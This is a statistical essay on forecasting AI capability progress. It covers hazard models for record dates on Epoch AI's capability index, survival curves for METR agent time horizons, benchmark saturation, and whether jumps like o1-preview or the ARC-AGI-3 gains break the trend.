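By model, records seem to come faster and faster. By date there is no acceleration, and discounting the old counts changes nothing. Nearly all of the apparent speed-up comes from companies releasing several strong variants on one day. (Epoch AI counts 17 leading models since GPT-4, one more than the 16 record dates here.)

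Even the count by model is weak evidence that the rate has changed. With discounting, the 80% interval for its current rate is about 3.3 to 6.6, which includes the constant rate of 4.4. For record dates, the interval is 1.9 to 4.6 with discounting and 2.2 to 4.3 without. The chance of at least one record date in the following three months is 77% with discounting and 78% without.

Discounting matters more if the series begins at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The long quiet period that followed lowers the constant rate to 2.4 record dates per half-year. The discounted rate is 3.0, because the hazard rose in early 2024 and the discounted model gives little weight to the earlier period. A forecaster who starts the count in 2024 makes the same adjustment by hand.

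A revision to the index can also create or remove a record. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in an earlier edition, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the July table, Fable 5 has 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29, so Fable 5 never led. Counting Fable 5 as a record would raise the discounted rates from 4.8 to 5.2 by model and from 3.2 to 3.6 by date. Both models' confidence intervals are about 11 points wide, so the 0.29-point gap is too small to show which is better. Epoch AI notes that it treats any increase as a change of leader, and that several leads would last longer if it required statistical significance.

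The record dates are also too regular for a Poisson process, in which the variance of the counts should about equal their mean. The five counts by date have a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 0.7. The waits between record dates are too regular as well. The 16 waits in the table below include GPT-5.5 Pro's lead, which had lasted 68 days by the end of June 2026 and had not yet ended.

| Days since the last record | Waits still running at the start | Records | Hazard over the three weeks |
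|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 22–42 | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| 43–63 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 64–84 | 4 | 1 | 25–33% |
| 85–105 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

A constant hazard with the same average would be about 31% in every row. With that hazard, the probability that all 16 waits would last more than 21 days is only about 0.3%. The 21-day cutoff makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the shortest wait happened to be 22 days. Still, the lack of short waits makes sense, because a company that has just released its best model usually needs time to build a better one, and each record gives rivals a higher score to beat. The last rows have too few waits to show what happens later. For a forecast over the next month, the time since the last record is probably more useful than any discounting of old half-years.

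A forecast of the score also needs the average gain per record. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier rose 35.5 points, an average of 2.2 per record date or 1.6 per record-setting model. Multiplying either gain by its matching yearly rate gives growth of 14 points a year. Multiplying the gain per date by the yearly rate of record-setting models would wrongly give almost 20.

### Lessons from speedrunning

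AI benchmarks have few records, so Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game fastest. Their data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records.

They forecast the timing and the size of records separately. For timing, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the wait between records against the record's number in its series. If the waits were getting longer, they simulated future waits from this line. If not, they drew them at random from past waits, because they didn't believe waits could keep shrinking exponentially. For size, they used a power law in which improvements shrink as records accumulate.

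Together the two parts forecast the record eight weeks ahead with a root mean square error of 3.17%, about a fifth lower than the 3.99% from assuming no change. The improvement is statistically clear, so a simple model of waits and gains can beat "no change" over a short horizon in a field with long series of records.

Erdil and Sevilla's machine-learning test measured how well they could predict the size of an improvement, but not when it would come. They collected results up to November 2021 and used 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements each. They left out the last improvement on each benchmark and predicted its size, with an error of 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for predicting zero improvement. But every benchmark in the test had improved, so predicting zero was always wrong.

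Most of the gain in accuracy came from sharing information between series. Erdil and Sevilla's main model gave each speedrunning category its own intercept and slope, drawn from a common distribution. After fitting on just three records per category, it had an error of 3.29% in predicting the size of later improvements. Predicting no improvement gave 3.55%, and an exponential moving average gave 3.79%. The moving average, which resembles a Kalman filter with a fixed gain, did worst even though they chose its rate of decay with hindsight. With 30 records per category, the methods that used past improvements were almost equally accurate.

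They had also tried hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state switches between values over time. When fitted to the data, these tended to become fixed, deterministic models, and a simple regression did at least as well. Only a few series contained a visible break in trend, so there was little data on how such breaks behave. A state-space model of AI records would have even less.

The paper also rules out the explanation that every new attempt is a random draw from one fixed distribution. Under that explanation, if 10% of draws would beat the current record, it takes about ten draws to beat it. On average, only 5% of draws would beat the new record, so the next one takes about twenty. In the long run, the waits grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, with each record if the number of attempts per month is constant.

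In both speedrunning and machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits between records were constant or grew slowly. The ECI waits fit this pattern, averaging 37 days for the first three after Claude 3 Opus and 44 days for the last three. So either the number of attempts is growing exponentially or the attempts are getting better. The second explanation is more natural for AI models, and it matches how a state-space model works, with new models coming from a level that keeps rising.

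### From a drifting score to a crossing date

For a threshold, the forecaster usually knows how far away the frontier still is, which a hazard model based only on past events ignores. Epoch AI publishes a logistic curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any ECI level, so a threshold on a test can become a threshold on the index. In the notation of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a model reaches an expected score p at capability

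C = D + logit(p)/α

For a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, a score of 90% corresponds to a capability of 2.73.

Now suppose the frontier is d = 9 ECI points below a threshold. It gains μ = 14 points a year and receives level shocks that build up to a standard deviation of σ = 4 points over a year. If its path is a continuous random walk with drift, the chance that it has not yet crossed by time t is

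S(t) = Φ((d − μt)/(σ√t)) − e^(2μd/σ²) Φ((−d − μt)/(σ√t))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The first term is the chance of being below the threshold at time t, and the second removes paths that crossed earlier and fell back. The median crossing time is 7.3 months. The hazards below are the chances of a first crossing in each quarter, given none before:

| Quarter | Growth of 14 points a year | 80% chance of 14 points, 20% chance of 4 | Constant hazard with a median of 7.3 months |
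|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 62% | 47% | 25% |
| 4 | 72% | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 29% | 25% |
| 6 | 78% | 20% | 25% |

A steadily rising score produces a hazard that starts near zero and climbs steeply. The constant hazard with the same median gives a 25% chance of gaining nine points in the first three months, while the score model puts that chance near zero.

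When the growth rate is uncertain, the hazard rises and then falls. A year without a crossing raises the probability of the slow 4-point rate from 20% to 74%. The possibility of slow growth also gives the forecast a long tail, with a 13% chance of no crossing after 18 months, compared with 0.4% if growth is known to be fast.

A local linear trend has no such simple formula, because its slope drifts too. The forecaster can simulate several thousand paths from the filter's latest estimates, with new models arriving at realistic intervals, and record when each path first crosses the threshold. The hazard for a quarter is the share of paths that cross during that quarter, among those that had not crossed earlier. If the event is a published score above the threshold, the simulation should also add score noise for each new model, because one lucky result can exceed the threshold before the true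 level does.

A separately fitted hazard model should give roughly the same crossing probabilities, because both models describe one event. If they disagree by as much as the first row of the table, at least one is wrong. Usually the hazard model needs the remaining distance as an explanatory variable:

logit(hₖ) = αₖ − β × distanceₖ

If β is positive, the hazard rises as the frontier gets closer to the threshold. The intercept can still drift to reflect factors other than distance, such as how often companies run the test. A sudden jump in the score would disrupt both models' forecasts, but forecasters can treat such jumps as random arrivals with their own hazard.

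### Benchmark age and saturation

Forecasters may also want to know when a test will stop being useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and defined saturation as the point where the top models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. For each benchmark they compared the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

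SE is the standard error of the difference. An index close to 1 means the differences among the top five scores could be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for saturation.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older tests, at 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years and 42.9% of those up to two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on many properties, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects. Older tests were more saturated, and tests with more questions were less so. Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, though only four benchmarks in the sample were private.

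The effect of test size is partly built into the index. The standard error is

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

where n is the number of questions. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.96 with 500 questions and 0.63 with 50,000. The models' scores are identical in both cases, yet only the smaller test is saturated. A regression of this index on test size will recover some of that formula.

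The date on which a benchmark "saturates" could move by years depending on the standard error formula, even if the scores don't change. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n in their index to keep huge test sets from dominating. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2% and the index is 0.92, whereas dividing by n would give 0.14. When they tried the usual formula across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

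The study's regression explains each benchmark's index in one snapshot, so it doesn't forecast dates. Fitting a hazard model requires knowing when each benchmark became saturated, and a snapshot shows only whether it already has. The snapshot also mixes the effect of ageing with differences between generations of tests, because a benchmark from 2018 may have been easier from the start. Requiring recent leaderboard data also introduced selection bias by excluding tests that developers had abandoned.

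The two percentages are enough to reject the simplest hazard model, in which every benchmark has the same constant hazard of saturation. Under that model, if 42.9% of benchmarks were saturated by age two at the latest, at least 75% should be saturated by age five, but the observed share is 54.5%. The samples are small, but benchmarks probably differ a lot in how long they last.

The event may also be reversible, but a standard hazard model assumes that an event happens once and is final. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 while its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better model could spread the scores out again. A forecaster would need a stricter definition of the event, such as a high index that lasts for a year, and a dated history of scores for each benchmark.

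## How failure risk changes within a task

Survival analysis can also describe how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Time is then measured by how long a human would take to do the task, instead of by the calendar. The event is failure, and S(t) is the share of tasks of length t that the agent completes. Most published trends follow the 50% time horizon, but few people would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time. Forecasters therefore need the shape of S(t) to get from the 50% horizon to the horizons at 80% or 99% success, and to estimate when agents might become reliable enough to use.

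### Three success curves

Forecasters have fitted three curves to METR's results. In each formula, h is the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Success on a task of length t | Horizon at success rate p |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) |
| Constant hazard | 2^(−t/h) | h × (ln p / ln 0.5) |
| Weibull | 2^(−(t/h)^κ) | h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ) |

METR uses the log-logistic curve, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. A larger β makes the success rate fall more steeply around h. The Weibull curve has a hazard proportional to t^(κ − 1), so the hazard falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the work done so far doubles.

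With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 93% of six-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. With a Weibull curve at κ = 0.6, where the hazard falls over time, it completes 84% and 20%. For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard therefore gives a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

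In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant hazard as the simplest explanation of METR's original data. If a task is a long chain of steps, failing any step fails the whole task, and the risk of failure per minute of human work never changes, then the chance of success declines exponentially with task length. The agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

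If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, or about a third. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard would also explain why both horizons had doubled about every seven months, since halving the hazard doubles every horizon. Ord judged by eye that the exponential fitted about as well as METR's curve, though it has one parameter fewer, and he called for a formal comparison.

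A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the mismatch is larger than he thought. People may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or the sample may have mixed people of different ability. In a footnote, Ord added that a mix of easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

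Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every agent. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but κ was not clearly related to model size.

The evidence for the Weibull over METR's own log-logistic curve was weak. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Hamilton also warned that length and difficulty are strongly correlated in METR's tasks, so it is hard to tell which of them κ describes.

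In February 2026, Ord gave up his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, which is a special case of it, but he was convinced by the finding that the Weibull shape parameter κ was significantly below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard rate falls during a task. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated κ similar to that of other agents, because a low κ would explain its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon.

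He also pointed out that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. The gap depends on the fitted parameters. If the two curves agree at 20% and 80% success and κ is 0.6, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four. Current data can't settle which estimate is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Hamilton estimated that detecting a difference between the curves at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

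### Why a mix of tasks can hide the hazard

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned Ord's footnote into a proof that these fits can't establish a falling hazard within a task. For example, an agent could have a constant hazard on every task, but a half-life of four hours on the easy half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the hard half.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
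|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

The average success rate falls from 45% at one hour to 36% at two hours. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, it would fall to 20%, but nearly all the successes on two-hour tasks come from the easy half. A Weibull curve through the two averages has κ of about 0.4, which looks like a steeply falling hazard even though no individual task has one.

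Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, if k is the Weibull shape within each task, k need only be at least β for a log-logistic curve and at least κ for a fitted Weibull curve. Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore consistent with falling, constant or rising hazards within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted κ was 0.532.

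METR's single-run data can show that the hazard rises within tasks, but never that it falls. If the success curve is log-logistic with β above 1, the hazard within tasks must rise at some point. The 80% horizon of a log-logistic curve is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, so β exceeds 1 when the ratio of the two is above a quarter. This check works only if the curve is log-logistic. A single constant hazard shared by all tasks gives an exponential curve, whose ratio is 0.322 even though the hazard never rises.

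OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every task had the same constant hazard, the second figure would be about 21%. But success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Such large differences in difficulty could explain why success fell less than expected on longer tasks, even if the risk of failure did not fall during a task.

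### What repeated runs can show

Zhao's solution is to give the agent each task twice and record how often both runs succeed. In the example, the chance of two successes on a one-hour task is 71% (84% squared) for the easy half and 0.4% (6% squared) for the hard half. The average is 36%, the same as the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. These match because, with a constant hazard, two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, whatever the mix of difficulty.

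To extend this to other hazards, let Z be the difficulty of a task, s a constant that sets the time scale, and exp(−Z(t/s)^k) the chance of success. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). This equals the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where P₂ is the two-run success curve. On a chart with task length in doublings, the two curves are 1/k apart horizontally. A gap of exactly one doubling means a constant hazard, a wider gap means a falling hazard, and a narrower gap means a rising one. If the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the curves would coincide.

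METR's account of GPT-5 allows a rough estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its 50% horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. A constant hazard would give 33% if β is 1. The higher figure corresponds to a gap of about half a doubling, which implies a rising hazard.

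Zhao also proves a version that doesn't assume a Weibull shape. The average hazard at any point in a task is the total risk so far divided by the length of work so far. If this average never rises as the task goes on, the gap must be at least one doubling at every length. A gap reliably below one doubling would therefore rule out both a constant and a steadily falling hazard, although the hazard could still fall during part of a task.

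### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's public records of individual runs on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its suite. Runs launched together could fail for a shared reason, such as a broken server. This would make an agent look more consistent than it is and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore ran a stricter analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches.

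In version 1.0, all five frontier models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had gaps clearly below one doubling in the stricter analysis. GPT-5's gap was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.54. Version 1.1 gave a less consistent answer. The table counts frontier models whose whole interval was below one doubling:

| Tasks and pairs of runs | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
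|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All tasks, pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks with measured human times, all pairs | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Tasks with estimated human times, all pairs | none possible | 0 of 6 |

Splitting the tasks widens the intervals because each subset has less data, but it also changed the estimates. Across all eligible models in version 1.1, the median gap was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. The median gap is larger in both subsets than in the full set, so combining the two kinds of task may have created part of the apparent rise. Errors in the human times could also contribute, and Zhao could not identify the cause.

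None of the main analyses in either version produced an interval entirely above one doubling, so the repeated runs provide no support for the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

The version 1.0 result also holds only if the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, the decision to rerun a task does not depend on its results in a way that distorts the sample, and the single-run curve is log-logistic. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results and has released the scripts.

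An even stronger assumption is that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so a rising hazard could mean that mistakes accumulate during the work, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by cutting one long task at several points and running each shortened version repeatedly.

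The answer matters to someone who wants to extend a particular job. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour job and the same kind of work continues for a second hour, its chance of completing both hours is 64% with a constant hazard, 71% with k = 0.6 and 41% with k = 2. The single-run curve is enough to forecast what share of METR's tasks an agent will complete.

### Converting a 50% date into an 80% date

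If every horizon doubles every D months and the 80% horizon is a fraction r of the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length later by

lag = D × log₂(1/r)

At the original doubling time of seven months, Ord put the lag at about one year for 80% success and four years for 99%. Recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which gives these lags:

| Curve | 80% horizon, share of 50% | Lag, months | 99% horizon, share of 50% | Lag, months |
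|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 6.5 | 1/69 | 24 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 7.3 | 1/110 | 27 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 0.18 | 10 | 1/312 | 33 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 | 11 | 1/1,160 | 41 |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5 of 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.18. Suppose the 50% horizon reaches eight hours at the start of January. The 80% horizon would then reach eight hours in mid-July under a constant hazard, but only in late October at GPT-5's ratio.

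The curve also shows how quickly success improves on tasks of a fixed length. When the 50% horizon reaches eight hours, agents complete half of eight-hour tasks by definition. After two more doublings, which take eight months, they complete 84% of these tasks under a constant hazard and 75% under a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

The gap may be wider on real work. If the hazard were constant, OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam estimates 16 minutes from the company's data, even after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For work like this, a forecaster who estimates the 80% horizon as a third of the 50% horizon will expect reliable agents too early.

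### When the ratio drifts

All these lags assume a constant ratio. If r changes, the two horizons grow at different speeds:

80% growth = 50% growth + change in log₂ r

with all three in doublings per month. At a four-month doubling time, the 50% horizon grows by 0.25 doublings a month. If r starts at 0.18 and halves every year, the 80% horizon grows by only 0.167 doublings a month and doubles every six months. The lag for reaching today's 50% horizon then increases from 10 months to 15. If r instead doubles every year, the lag falls to a little over seven months, though r can't keep doubling for long because the 80% horizon can't exceed the 50% horizon.

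The ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon seems to be falling in recent estimates. The slopes that Zhao fitted on version 1.1 imply ratios of 0.22 for o3, 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the ratio roughly halved between April 2025 and February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites similar figures from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of 0.125.

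Much of this drop could come from how the curves fit a few results. When METR left out Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, raising the ratio from 0.10 to above 0.22. The ratio also depends on the choice of tasks. Zhao's slopes for GPT-5 imply a ratio of 0.29 on version 1.0 and 0.17 on version 1.1.

METR also tried giving all models one shared slope, which forces the ratio to be constant. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative, including the usual separate slope for each model. METR's figures for it imply a ratio of about 0.19, which is a sensible default for a forecast and gives a lag of just under 10 months at a four-month doubling time. Ratios from 0.10 to 0.25 would give lags between 8 and 13 months, and the interval for the 80% forecast should include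 that uncertainty.

In a state-space model, the forecaster can add log₂ r as another state with its own small drift, so that new 80% results gradually update the conversion. A simpler alternative is to forecast the 80% horizon as its own series. In the figures Metavert relays, the interval around the 80% horizon runs from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. That is 1.7 doublings, less than half the width of the interval around the 50% horizon. A Kalman filter would therefore adjust its estimate by a larger share of each forecast error in the 80% series, provided METR fits the same kind of success curve throughout.

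## Whether benchmark progress is smooth

A sudden jump in a benchmark score can make forecasts from both a fixed trend line and a Kalman filter inaccurate. Forecasters therefore need to know how often such jumps reflect a real jump in ability rather than only the way a test converts ability into a score.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies that the research group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress arrive in one step:

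size = (new value − last value) / past growth per year − years since the last value

Suppose a series had been gaining 2 units a year when it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the elapsed time so that a long pause followed by a catch-up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump.

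The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years, large if it was at least 100, and robust if, in their judgment, it clearly broke an established trend.

| | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

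Ten events produced all 14 large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, added roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. On average, such discontinuities accounted for 1.4% of a trend's new data points but 14% of its total progress.

These rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the group went looking for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, neither of its two AI series had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, a result widely credited with starting the deep-learning boom. (The contest had only two years of earlier results, so AlexNet's baseline was very short.)

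Several of the historical jumps also began a period of faster growth. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and the growth rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft raised the airspeed record by the equivalent of only 19 years of progress, but the yearly gain in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. For a forecast several years ahead, the change in growth rate mattered more than the jump.

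The measure depends heavily on which curve describes past progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of ten or more years of progress if earlier growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic. Assuming hyperbolic growth also shrinks the discontinuity for the SS Great Eastern, an enormous civilian steamship, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

### How big was o1-preview?

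The best-known candidate for a jump in recent AI progress is o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024. In Epoch AI's ECI table with data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130, so the frontier rose by 3.0 points a year between them. Twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview scored 135.77, a gain of 5.77 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.9 years. Subtracting the twelve weeks it took leaves a discontinuity of 1.7 years.

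Other reasonable baselines give much smaller jumps:

| Baseline | Points a year | Size of the o1-preview jump, years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's line through record-setting non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI's earlier fit, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.3 |

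The first row follows AI Impacts' usual practice of taking the average growth between the first and last points. It gives the largest jump because GPT-4 was almost unbeaten for a year. The last row starts when that pause ended. A forecaster in August 2024 could have defended using the first or last row, but not the second, which includes models released later.

The scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so on the first baseline the jump equals anywhere from half a year to almost three years of progress at the old rate. If GPT-4's true score is at the top of its interval, GPT-4 was already as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The old growth rate would then be about zero, and the jump could not be meaningfully expressed in years. The smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, scores 136.64 in this edition. Using it instead raises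 the estimate from 1.7 years to 2.0.

All of these figures are far below ten years, but that threshold is poorly suited to the ECI. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to exceed 30 points, and the frontier gained only 36 points in total from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 holds the record in this edition of the index, but not in the July edition. Even an eight-month jump would cause a serious error in a one-year forecast.

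It is more useful to compare the first reasoning models with the ordinary scatter of scores. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models has a 90% prediction interval of about 127 to 138 for mid-September 2024, and both o1-preview and o1-mini fall inside it. The full o1, which OpenAI released that December, scores 142.7, above the interval's upper limit of 139 by then. The first reasoning models could therefore have been high scores within the old trend's normal scatter, and the break became clear only three months later.

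### Steep benchmarks and a steady index

Scores on single benchmarks have changed far more abruptly than the ECI. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, AI agents must work out the rules and goals of small games without instructions. The best launch score in March 2026 was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Intermediate scores appear in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and a later report in The Decoder.

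| Model | Released (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | Gain, points | Gain, logits | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 0.37% | | | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | 0.06 | 0.2 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 | after this edition |

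Each gain is larger than the one before in percentage points, but the last four gains are about the same size in logits. Progress is still very fast, at about 1.5 logits a month from Opus 4.8 to Astra, but it looks like a sustained rise rather than a single jump.

Between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose seventyfold while the ECI score rose by only 2.9 points. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Opus 5 set an ECI record. The equation behind the index, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is compatible with both results because it gives each benchmark its own slope. Steady growth in ability can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on one benchmark and slow progress on another. At 14 ECI points a year, scores on a benchmark with a slope of one logit per point rise from 1% to 99% in eight months, while the same rise takes more than three years on a benchmark with a slope of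 0.2.

The test setup can change the score as much as a new model does. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping its reasoning and summarizing old context instead of cutting it off. That gap is 2.0 logits, larger than the gap between any two successive models in the table.

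GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on the harness. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) contrasts the 62.7% with 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's settings, and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that score can be added to the table only if it comes from the Standard harness.

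FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a less extreme case. The best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra held the top score, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, the rise is 6.6 logits in 14 months. If ability grew by 14 ECI points a year, an ordinary S-curve with a slope of 0.4 logits per point would produce the whole rise without any jump in ability.

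The highest ECI score has risen steadily. Epoch AI fitted a single line, with a slope of 14 points a year, to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 lie within 2.2 points of the line, so none is more than about two months ahead or behind. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth since April 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

Some of this regularity comes from averaging. If ten benchmarks each jumped from 0% to 100% overnight, one every three months, their average would rise by ten points a quarter even though no individual score moved smoothly. The ECI is more sophisticated than an average, but it also combines many tests that become solvable at different times. Its smoothness is good evidence that a forecaster can extrapolate the index, but weaker evidence about any particular skill. Someone forecasting a single test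 can't assume their errors will be as small as the index's.

### How a smooth ability can look like a jump

Take the constant hazard of the previous section, but count steps instead of minutes. If an agent completes each of L independent steps with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task is

S = p^L

With 20 steps:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
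| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
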